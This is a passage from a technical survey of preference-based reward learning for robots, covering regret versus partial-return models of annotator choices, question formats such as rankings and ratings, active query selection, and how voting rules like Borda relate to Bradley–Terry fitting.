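| −0.1 | 3 | −5 | −0.1 |
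| +0.1 | 7 | 15 | 0.1 |

With a constant of −0.1, the robot does best by going straight through the door. With +0.1 it does best by loitering until the last moment, and with −0.3 by throwing itself to the ground. All three reward functions fit the annotator's comparisons equally well.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in their experiments for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where the standard method performed very badly until they corrected for it. One solution is to make every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this, though their reason was that ending an episode when the robot falls reveals something about the task. They replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero, which sets the constant by convention. T-REX mapped its Atari rewards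 to between 0 and 1, so every extra step of play added to the total reward. That suits games in which surviving longer usually means a higher score, but it would be a poor choice for the robot at the door.

Another solution is to continue a finished episode with blank steps that always earn 0. If the robot falls after three steps of a ten-step clip, the clip has three live steps and seven blank ones. Adding $c$ to the reward for each live step raises the clip's score by $3c$, compared with $10c$ for a clip with no fall. These additions no longer cancel when the two clips are compared, so the comparisons contain some information about $c$.

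### Judging decisions instead of totals

Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge clips by partial return at all. They propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip departs from the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. The definition needs two quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return it would expect if it first had to take action $a$. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is the total that its actions gave away:

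$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Writing $\text{logistic}(x)$ for $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the two accounts of how people choose are:

$$P_{\text{partial return}}(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r-\sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big),$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ simplifies to $V^*(s_0)-\left(\sum r+V^*(s_n)\right)$. This is the most the agent could have earned from the start of the clip, minus the sum of what it did earn and the most it can still earn from where it ended up.

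Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The second formula therefore gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

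Partial return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape brings a penalty and the first car has not yet received one, so the first car has the higher partial return. It also has the higher regret, which makes its clip the worse one by that measure. Where chance is involved, a bad decision can have a high partial return, as when someone buys a lottery ticket that happens to win.

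Knox and colleagues proved that regret also has a theoretical advantage. If people judge by regret, and there are unlimited judgements of every possible pair of segments, the best-fitting reward function must lead to the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Segments of optimal actions have a regret of exactly zero and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best. A constant added to the reward is not a problem either, because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes the regrets.

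Partial return fails this test in at least three situations. The first is when episodes vary in length, because of the added constant. The second is when clips are one step long, because the judgements then can't be used to work out how heavily to discount later rewards. The third is when people choose without any randomness. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who judges by outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her rankings can't be used to work out whether to take the gamble.

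### What people did in a grid world

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the score on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. Participants learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the team removed people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, 1,812 judgements from 50 people remained.

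Everyone had learned the same reward, so the team could calculate both statistics for each clip and see which predicted the choices better. Guessing gives an average logistic loss of 0.69, while partial return gave 0.62 and regret 0.57. In terms of probability, the models typically gave people's actual choices about a 54 and a 57 per cent chance. Regret predicted better, but neither model predicted people closely. A second test gave stronger evidence for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that left the van better placed, with a correlation of about 0.3, which partial return cannot explain.

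The team then learned rewards from these judgements. The regret model produced near-optimal delivery routes more often with sets of about 90 judgements or fewer, and both models always produced them with about 180 or more. These results include a second batch of clips that the team had collected solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return policies did worse than a van moving at random.

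In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later used the same game to try to push people towards one way of judging or the other. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret made their choices fit the displayed measure better. Training people to calculate either measure also worked, with ten people in each group. When people trained in this game were tested in a different one, only the partial-return training carried over. But untrained people's choices in the new game fitted the regret model better than the trained people's choices fitted partial return. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly towards partial return.

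People in these games therefore seem inclined to judge clips by regret without being told to. Both studies come from overlapping teams and use small grids, where a computer can work out the best policy. That is much harder for a walking robot. The software needs the best policy to calculate regret, but the best policy depends on the reward it is still learning. Even on the grid, Knox and colleagues used an approximation built from policies they had prepared in advance.

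### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, most systems are fitting the wrong formula, yet many of them work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Both formulas add up one number per step and compare the totals. If the judgements come from regret, the number the network learns for each step estimates the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is that step's regret with the sign reversed. For the robot in the earlier example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, whereas the true reward is −1 for both.

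The exact advantage is safe to use as a reward. The best action in every state earns 0 and any other action earns less, so the agent maximises its return by always choosing the best action. The agent also learns faster, because it can tell immediately from each reward whether the action was good. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this result to apply the ordinary method to regret-based judgements.

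A real network learns the advantage only approximately, which brings back the added constant. If the estimates are slightly too high, the best actions earn a little more than 0, and the robot may find a loop, a series of steps that ends where it began, with a positive total reward. Without discounting, it can earn an unlimited return by repeating the loop forever, even if it should finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will end the episode even in tasks where it should keep going.

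Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with synthetic labels. They compared an agent that treated the learned scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total score predicted which would do better. Adding blank steps after the end of an episode moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0 but not to 0.

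Taking the highest-scoring action is simpler and avoids the constant. But an advantage describes good decisions in one environment. If somebody builds a wall between the robot and its goal, the old advantages are still highest for walking straight ahead, whereas a reward of −1 per step would let the robot learn a way round.

### When the annotator is wrong about the world

A person can judge by regret only if they know the best behaviour, and Assmus and colleagues argue that people often don't. They suggest that people can more easily judge how well the policy they are watching will do if it carries on, so their formula adds an estimate of that future return to the reward in the clip.

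Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how an annotator's false beliefs can lead a method to infer the wrong reward. An annotator wants a robot to reach some treasure on a grid quickly. One clip ends at the left edge, and a longer one takes a route towards the treasure. If she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, she will choose the first clip. A method based on regret assumes that she understands the grid, so it infers a large reward at the left edge to explain her choice, and the robot then goes there.

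Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, $\sum r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$, where $V(s_T)$ is the annotator's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The software fits $r$ and $V$ separately. Her mistake about the grid ends up in $V$, and the robot trains only on $r$. In chess, people who want to win may often choose clips in which their side captures the opponent's queen. The method would put the capture's value in $V$, as a step towards winning, and keep the reward for the win itself. Marklund and Van Roy support this with a proof and with computational tests in which the chooser has false beliefs. The method also works for people who do judge by partial return, since $V$ can be zero.

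They are less convincing when they cite Christiano and colleagues as evidence that people look ahead. Christiano and colleagues suggested that their learned rewards favoured behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. But they were discussing runs with 1,400 synthetic labels, which were based only on the reward inside each clip.

### Giving some moments more weight

All of these accounts count every step equally, but people may judge a clip by one striking moment, such as a fall. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) allows for this with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, so the reward can reflect, for example, how many times the robot has already turned over.

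The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each task themselves. On four maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained with Preference Transformer scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard sum and 59 for the true reward. A model that used the history but weighted all steps equally scored only 24, so the history alone does not explain the improvement. The gain was also large for walking and hopping (84 against 62) but small for robot arms (75 against 73). In the maze, the weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. The one-legged Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 human answers, but failed to learn it with a reward based only on the current step.

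The weights help explain the annotator's choice, but the agent receives only $\hat r_t$ as its reward at each step, so a fall that settled the comparison doesn't automatically count for more in training. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds step weights to the Bradley–Terry model, and notes that most methods don't address how to divide credit within a trajectory.

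Kim and colleagues also found that human labels often disagreed with synthetic labels based on partial return. On some of the easier tasks, the standard model did better with the synthetic labels, which is unsurprising because they follow the rule that the model assumes. Testing with such labels can make the sum-of-rewards assumption look better than it is, so *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses regret to generate its synthetic labels.

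### Rewarding improvement

A different approach leaves the fitting unchanged and alters what the agent receives. In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a network learns a preference score $S(s)$ for each state, using the Bradley–Terry formula and the usual sum over the trajectory. The agent's reward is then the change in that score:

$$r_t=S(s_t)-S(s_{t-1}).$$

If the scores in four successive states are 2, 3, 3 and 5, the rewards are the changes in score, which are 1, 0 and 2. They add up to 3, the last score minus the first. Adding 100 to every score leaves the rewards unchanged. A robot also can't gain reward by going in circles, since the changes around a loop add up to zero.

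This might seem to make everything except the final state irrelevant, but discounting prevents that. With a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, the discounted return of an endless run works out as

$$-S(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}S(s_t),$$

which is a weighted average of all later scores, minus the starting score. The robot still does best by reaching good states early and staying in them.

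Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to follow speed commands on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rather than people, compared 500 pairs of trajectories separately for speed, stability and smoothness. The network learned a score for each, and the engineers combined the scores using hand-chosen weights, giving smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles. Over five training runs per terrain, the resulting policies matched those trained on an expert's hand-written reward on every terrain and beat them on some. They also did better than policies trained on reward code written by a language model and policies trained with LAPP, an earlier method that uses one overall judgement. LAPP normally adds a hand-written reward, which the team left out for a fair comparison.

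When Chen and colleagues used the raw scores as rewards instead of the changes in score, MAPL learned more slowly and ended up substantially worse on all four terrains. But when they rewarded changes in the other two methods, learning often stalled or became unstable. They attribute this to the poorer quality of those methods' scores, though they did not test this explanation separately. Rewarding improvement seems to help only when the scores are already good. MAPL's scores may be better partly because it asks about speed, stability and smoothness separately. The language model agreed with the expert's reward on 88 per cent of pairs for speed, 76 per cent for stability and 98 per cent for smoothness, but on only 63 per cent when a single question covered all three.

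## Which form of question gets most from people?

MAPL got more accurate answers from a language model by asking about speed, stability and smoothness separately. The form of the answer also matters. Annotators can compare clips in pairs, rank several at once, or rate them one at a time, and these formats differ in how much information they give the reward model and how much annotators have to watch and remember.

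### How much can one answer contain?

Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit if both replies were equally likely beforehand, and an answer to a question with $m$ possible answers contains at most $\log_2 m$ bits. There are 24 ways to order four clips, so a ranking of four contains up to 4.6 bits, but the annotator has to watch four clips to give it.

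| Question | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Most bits per clip watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best of five | 5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Ranking of three | 6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranking of five | 120 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Rating, two classes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rating, five classes | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

By this measure, rankings give more information than pairwise comparisons, longer rankings give more than shorter ones, and a five-class rating gives the most per clip. These are upper limits, because an answer contains less information if the software could have predicted it or the annotator gave it carelessly. Early in training, when almost every clip shows the robot falling over, nearly every rating will be "very bad" and add little, but a comparison can still identify the less clumsy fall.

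*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports results consistent with the table. In simulated driving and landing tasks, with 25 questions each, the algorithm learned the reward faster from full rankings than from choices of a favourite. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. The two formats have similar limits (2.6 and 2.3 bits per answer), but the ranking needs two fewer clips per question.

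Rankings can also reveal differences between people that pairs hide. Suppose half the annotators rank the sprint above the walk and the walk above the shuffle, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, exactly as it would if everyone chose at random. The rankings give the game away, because only two of the six possible orders ever appear. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use this to learn several reward functions from answers that carry no record of who gave them. They rely on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues, which guarantees that rankings of $K$ clips can almost always separate $M$ sets of preferences if

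$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

Rankings of six clips can separate two sets of preferences, and rankings of eight can separate up to six. This guarantee assumes unlimited answers, but shorter rankings may sometimes be enough.

### Do longer rankings help?

The full Plackett–Luce fit eventually needs less data than rank-breaking because it gives each part of a ranking its proper weight, while rank-breaking weights all the overlapping pairs equally. A general result in statistics implies that the full fit has the smaller random error once there are enough rankings, provided people choose as the model describes. Zhu and colleagues checked this in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both methods became more accurate as the rankings accumulated, but the full fit had the smaller error, by a larger margin with nine items.

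This compares two ways of using the same rankings, so it doesn't establish that a ranking of nine is better than a ranking of four. Zhu and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the error with a limited number of rankings. For rank-breaking, this limit doesn't depend directly on the length of the rankings, but for the full fit it grows with the square of the length, so it is 16 times higher for eight clips than for two. It would be odd if extra information did so much harm, and they suspect that their calculation is too pessimistic.

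Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that earlier guarantees don't improve with longer rankings and can even get worse. Katkuri and colleagues summarise their result as showing that longer rankings do reduce the amount of data needed under the Plackett–Luce model, provided that the software picks suitably informative items to rank. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) covers the simpler problem of finding a nearly best item in a fixed list. Its algorithm uses rank-breaking to make the search $m$ times more efficient when each answer ranks the top $m$ items.

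Lee and colleagues' better results with rank-breaking are compatible with the theory, because the full fit's advantage depends on having plentiful rankings and annotators who follow the Plackett–Luce model all the way down the list. Annotators might instead choose the best clips carefully and put the rest in any order. In the earlier example of a single update from one ranking of four clips, the full fit put 55 per cent of the total spread in scores between the last two clips, compared with 33 per cent for rank-breaking. Careless ordering at the bottom would therefore distort the full fit more, which is one possible reason rank-breaking did better.

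### A test with a machine doing the ranking

In August 2026, Katkuri and colleagues compared the two fits on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button, three tasks from the standard Meta-World collection. In each of 182 rounds, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that takes images as well as text, ranked four sets of three, four or five still images by how close the task was to completion. The software picked the images at random from everything the arm had done so far. For comparison, they also trained some arms on four pairs per round and others on the true reward. They ran every combination with five random seeds, or starting points, and tested each trained arm in 20 attempts. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

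| Judgements and fit | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, full fit | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 3, broken into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, full fit | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 4, broken into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, full fit | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 5, broken into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Separate pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

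The full fit had the higher average in three of the nine matched comparisons, and rank-breaking had it in the other six. Only the difference for rankings of five in the button task had a p-value below 0.05, at 0.045. But nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37 per cent of the time even if the two fits were equally good. After the Holm correction, which allows for the number of tests, the p-value rises to 0.405.

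Longer rankings didn't consistently help either. Four rankings of five images imply 40 pairs per round, but training on just four separate pairs worked about as well overall. The random choice of images may partly explain this, since the guarantee from Lee and colleagues requires informative sets. An extra test on the drawer task used one ranking of three images per round and only three seeds. Success rose from 27 to 93 per cent when the software chose images from different stages of the task.

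Five seeds are also too few to rule out a sizeable difference between the fits. For instance, success in the door task ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across seeds with rankings of four and the full fit.

The experiment is some evidence about the fitting step, but it can't show which format suits people. A vision-language model doesn't get tired and can rank five images in a single request, whereas a person has to watch five clips and remember the first while judging the last. The instructions also required a complete ranking however small the differences, and the model judged still images rather than whole clips. Even the evidence about fitting may not apply to people, because which fit works better could depend on the kind of mistakes the ranker makes, and people may make different ones.

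### How many clips can a person rank?

Katkuri and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparisons are popular partly because people struggle to rank several clips that differ only slightly. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to offer people no more than seven options. In the robot study by Dennler and colleagues, participants ranked only three behaviours at a time, to reduce the load on their working memory.

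In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) had people rank five signals at a time. The signals were videos on a screen, sounds and head movements that their robot, Kuri, uses to show what it is doing as it looks for lost items. Each of the 42 participants gave ten rankings, and the fifth and tenth compared earlier winners to identify the person's overall favourite. The software split every ranking into ten pairs, so each participant supplied 100 pairs from 50 viewings, whereas 100 separate comparisons would have taken 200. Because every participant used the same format, the study can't show whether these pairs were as accurate as separate comparisons.

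The study did compare ways of describing the signals to the reward model, which matter because a good question format cannot make up for a description that leaves out what people care about. Beforehand, 25 other people had designed signals for Kuri, partly by browsing a library of thousands and trying out the ones that looked interesting. The researchers trained a network to give similar descriptions to signals that people tried, and different ones to signals they ignored. Combined with a standard method, these descriptions best predicted the new participants' rankings of videos and sounds. For head movements they did no better than a network with random settings. When the reward was a simple weighted sum, even the best description matched people's favourites only loosely, averaging no more than 0.44 over the 100 pairs on a scale from −1 to 1.

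The 25 designers could also answer direct questions by choosing their favourite of three signals, which took 27 seconds on average. Trying out a signal from the library took 9 seconds. But a tryout is weaker evidence than a stated preference, because people often tried a signal just to see what the robot could do.

### When ratings beat comparisons

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on the same 20 people. Each person worked on one simulated task, either making a Cheetah run, a Swimmer swim or a Hopper do a backflip. They spent 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips, in random order.

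To learn from the ratings, the reward model predicts the return of each clip and rescales the predictions to between 0 and 1. It then divides this range into classes, placing the boundaries so that each class contains the same share of clips as the annotator assigned to it. If a strict annotator rates 80 per cent of the clips as bad, the upper boundary of the "bad" class goes just above the lowest 80 per cent of predicted returns. The method can therefore handle both strict and lenient annotators, as long as each is consistent.

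Participants gave about 14 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each answer contains at most one bit in either format, so ratings supplied more information per minute. A rating was quicker because it involved only one clip. Ratings took longer per clip, at 4.3 seconds, than comparisons, which took 6.9 seconds for two clips, or about 3.4 seconds each.

The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. This is modest evidence, because Cheetah and Swimmer had seven participants each and results differed greatly between individuals. One participant's ratings produced a Cheetah that failed badly. White and colleagues report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three most successful participants in each task, but they picked these participants after seeing the results. Hopper learned to do a backflip from both formats, and the researchers thought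 the backflip learned from ratings looked better. In the questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, though they liked the two formats equally.

The number of classes also matters. When one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using scales of two to eight classes, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. In tests with a synthetic labeller, extra classes helped a simulated Walker but hurt a four-legged robot, possibly because the labeller's evenly spaced boundaries didn't suit the robot.

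The R4 results described earlier also favour ratings over pairwise comparisons, at least when the ratings are simulated. The 2024 method's loss ignores that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) added a numerical target for each rating and got better results than the 2024 method on six simulated tasks. But they used only synthetic ratings and did not test pairwise comparisons.

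Ratings probably work best when the annotator already knows what good behaviour looks like and the clips vary widely in quality. White and colleagues' participants watched examples of good and bad behaviour beforehand, which gave them a shared scale. Ratings also let an annotator mark both clips as bad, which a comparison doesn't. They are less useful later in training, when most clips are decent and get the same rating, because the method doesn't distinguish between clips with equal ratings. White and colleagues therefore suggest starting with ratings and refining the reward with comparisons.

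### Building a long ranking from short questions

Another approach keeps the easy pairwise question but arranges the questions so that the answers form a long ranking. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one such method, LiRE, for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings.

Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE) keeps a list of clips in order of preference and inserts new ones by binary search. Suppose the list has seven clips. The annotator first compares the new clip with the fourth, then with the middle clip of whichever half it belongs in, then with one more. Those three answers determine how the new clip compares with all seven. The annotator can also call two clips equal, which ends the search early. Building a list of 15 clips this way takes at most 45 comparisons and yields 105 pairs. A list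 of 100 clips takes at most 573 comparisons and yields 4,950 pairs. According to LiRE's project page, each new clip needed about two comparisons.

The software then fits the reward model to pairs from the list. The list also gives a rough idea of distance, since a clip ten places below another is probably worse by more than its immediate neighbour is. To make use of this, LiRE changes the Bradley–Terry formula, using the scores themselves instead of their exponentials:

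$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{R(A)}{R(A)+R(B)}.$$

In the usual formula, an 80 per cent chance of winning always corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, whereas here it corresponds to a score ratio of four to one. If each clip in a list beats the one below it 80 per cent of the time, the scores might be 1, 4, 16 and so on, with the widest gaps between the best clips. This can help the agent tell good behaviour from very good behaviour, but the larger gaps come from the formula, not from the annotator's answers.

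On Meta-World tasks with 500 or 1,000 answers, LiRE did significantly better than existing methods in many cases. Both the list and the changed formula contributed to the improvement. LiRE also made better use of the order than SeqRank, an earlier method that builds shorter lists.

The drawback is that one wrong answer can put several pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the new clip is better than all seven in the list, but the annotator says it is worse than the fourth. It can then rank no higher than fifth, below four clips it should be above. With separate comparisons, the same mistake would have produced only one wrong pair. LiRE therefore suits careful annotators and clips with clear differences.

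### Choosing what to ask about

Whatever the format, some questions teach the reward model more than others. A common way to choose is information gain, which measures how much the software expects an answer to narrow down the person's preferences. Let $\omega$ stand for one possible set of preferences, such as how much weight the person gives to speed and to steadiness. The gain from a question is

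$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\omega)\big],$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $\mathbb{E}_{\omega}$ means the average over the preferences that the software still considers possible. The first term is high when the software can't predict the answer. The second is low when a person with definite preferences would answer reliably.

Suppose the software knows only that the annotator either loves speed or loves steadiness, with equal probability.

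| Question | Speed lover picks the first clip | Steadiness lover picks the first clip | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint or steady walk? | 95% | 5% | 0.71 |
| Two nearly identical walks? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Steady walk or fall? | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The software can't predict the answer about the two identical walks because the annotator would be guessing. A rule that favoured questions only for their unpredictable answers would rate this one as highly as the one about the sprint. Myers and colleagues make a similar criticism of an older rule, volume removal, which tends to select noisy questions that provide little information when people's answers are unreliable. Systems with neural networks often use a different rule. They train several reward models and ask about the clips on which the models disagree most, as White and colleagues did in their synthetic tests.

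Even a question with a high information gain can be hard to answer. Suppose the software estimates that an annotator values speed and steadiness about equally. Asking whether she prefers a fast, steady run to a slow stumble would be a waste, because the software can already predict her answer. To find the exact balance, it has to show her clips that its current estimate rates equally, such as a fast stumble and a slow, steady shuffle. As the estimate improves, these clips become nearly equal for her too, so she has little reason to prefer either, even though she can easily see the difference between them.

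People also stop seeing improvement in the clips. Dennler, Shi and colleagues measured this with simulated users in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), scoring behaviours from −1 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). With eight features to learn, the behaviours chosen for information gain averaged about 0 over 30 rankings, even though the software was learning the users' preferences well. CMA-ES averaged 0.69, but its suggestions are also hard to rank, because they look alike.

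CMA-ES-IG, Dennler and colleagues' clustered version of CMA-ES, is a compromise between the two. Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 tried all three methods on the robot arm and the small social robot described earlier. They scored each method from 0 to 8 for how well the robot seemed to adapt and how easy it was to teach. They also ranked the three methods, with 2 points for the favourite and 0 for the last.

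| Method | Robot adapts | Ease of use | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than both CMA-ES and information gain for adaptation and overall preference. For ease of use, it scored significantly higher only than CMA-ES. This suggests that people have more trouble with behaviours that look alike than with behaviours that are different but equally appealing. They seem to have disliked the lack of visible improvement with information gain, though 14 people are too few to be confident about the reasons.

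All of these measures are participants' own reports, so they don't show which method learned people's preferences most accurately. In simulations with 100 users per setting, the most accurate method depended on the number of features. Averaged over 30 rankings, the estimates from information gain matched the true preferences better than those from CMA-ES-IG with four features (0.93 against 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), but worse with 32 (0.37 against 0.52). With 32 features, information gain also took more than six seconds to choose each question, compared with about 0.005 seconds for CMA-ES-IG. Information gain may therefore be the most accurate method for a robot with only a few features to learn, even though people liked it least.

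## How should the votes of people who disagree be combined?

People may answer even good questions differently because they want different things. Three of the five people who watched the walking robot ranked the clips A (sprint), B (walk), C (shuffle), D (stand), and the other two ranked them B, C, D, A. Even if all five are competent and honest and each counts equally, their rankings don't determine which clip should earn the highest reward, because the common ways of combining them produce different winners.

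Head to head, the sprint beats each of the other clips by three votes to two, so it is the majority winner, also called the Condorcet winner. But if each person gives the clips 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last, the walk wins with 12 points, 6 from the sprint's three supporters and 6 from the other two people. The sprint gets 9, all from its supporters. These totals are called Borda scores, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the method for elections in eighteenth-century France. The table shows the results of applying five rules to the same rankings.

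| Rule | A (sprint) | B (walk) | C (shuffle) | D (stand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-place votes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-to-head wins | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 9 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Bradley–Terry fit to all pairs | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Plackett–Luce fit to the rankings | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

The Bradley–Terry fit puts the walk on top and predicts that a person will prefer the sprint to the walk 31 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of these people did. The full Plackett–Luce fit puts the sprint third, below the shuffle. Two people ranked the sprint last, and its loss to standing still in their final pick lowers its score the most. With enough rankings, the two fits agree if everyone's choices come from one shared set of scores, which is not the case for these five people.

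Methods described earlier could produce either winner. Christiano and colleagues pooled everyone's comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them, which here would favour the walk. Brown and colleagues, collecting human judgements of Atari play, labelled each pair with the most common of six answers, which here would favour the sprint. Engineers may not see either step as choosing a voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences applies a voting rule, most often Borda's, even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

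### Why a Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda score

The match between the Borda and Bradley–Terry orders is not a coincidence, and the proof is short. Suppose that people compare every pair of clips equally often, and that the model can give each clip any score it likes. Let $p(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer clip $y$ to clip $z$. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_{y\neq z}p(y,z)\,\ln \text{logistic}\big(R(y)-R(z)\big).$$

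At the lowest point of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero. For clip $y$ this means

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\text{logistic}\big(R(y)-R(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}p(y,z).$$

The right-hand side is the clip's Borda total divided by the number of people. For the sprint it is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, or 9 points divided by five. The left-hand side is the same sum calculated from the model's probabilities. The fit therefore has to match each clip's total, but it need not match the result for each pair. The model gives the sprint chances of 31, 62 and 87 per cent against the walk, the shuffle and standing still, which also add up to 1.8.

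Adding ½ to both sides, as if each clip had also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into $f(R(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z \text{logistic}(t-R(z))$. This function is the same for every clip and always increases with $t$, so a clip with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Like most researchers in this area, they write about language models, where the items are replies to a prompt. The proof doesn't depend on that, so it applies equally to video clips.

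Its conditions are harder to meet in robotics, though. A neural network can't score each clip independently, and software that chooses informative questions won't ask about every pair equally often. The software's choice of questions can also determine which clip comes first. If it asked these five people only about pairs that included the sprint, the sprint would win each comparison 60 to 40, and the fit would score it about 0.4 above the other three clips, which would tie.

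Taking majority labels first turns each $p(y,z)$ on the right-hand side of the equation into 1 or 0, so the sum counts how many rivals the clip beats in a majority vote. Ranking by that count is the Copeland rule. Because the labels here form a perfectly consistent ranking, the fit needs a small penalty on large scores. The clips keep the same order because the penalty only adds another increasing term to $f$.

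Majority labelling gives a 3–2 result the same label as a 5–0 result. The labels from our five people are the same as if all five had ranked the clips A, B, C, D, so the two cautious people have no influence on the reward. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers of language models do this on purpose, treating minority answers as noise. That makes sense if the minority misread the clips, but not if they prefer different behaviour.

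Engineers can also build the voting rule into the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes losses designed to approach either the Copeland rule or the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences. For the gaits, the Kemeny order is A, B, C, D, which contradicts six preferences, compared with seven if the walk comes first. The paper's experiments used synthetic preferences.

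### Is the compromise a good one?

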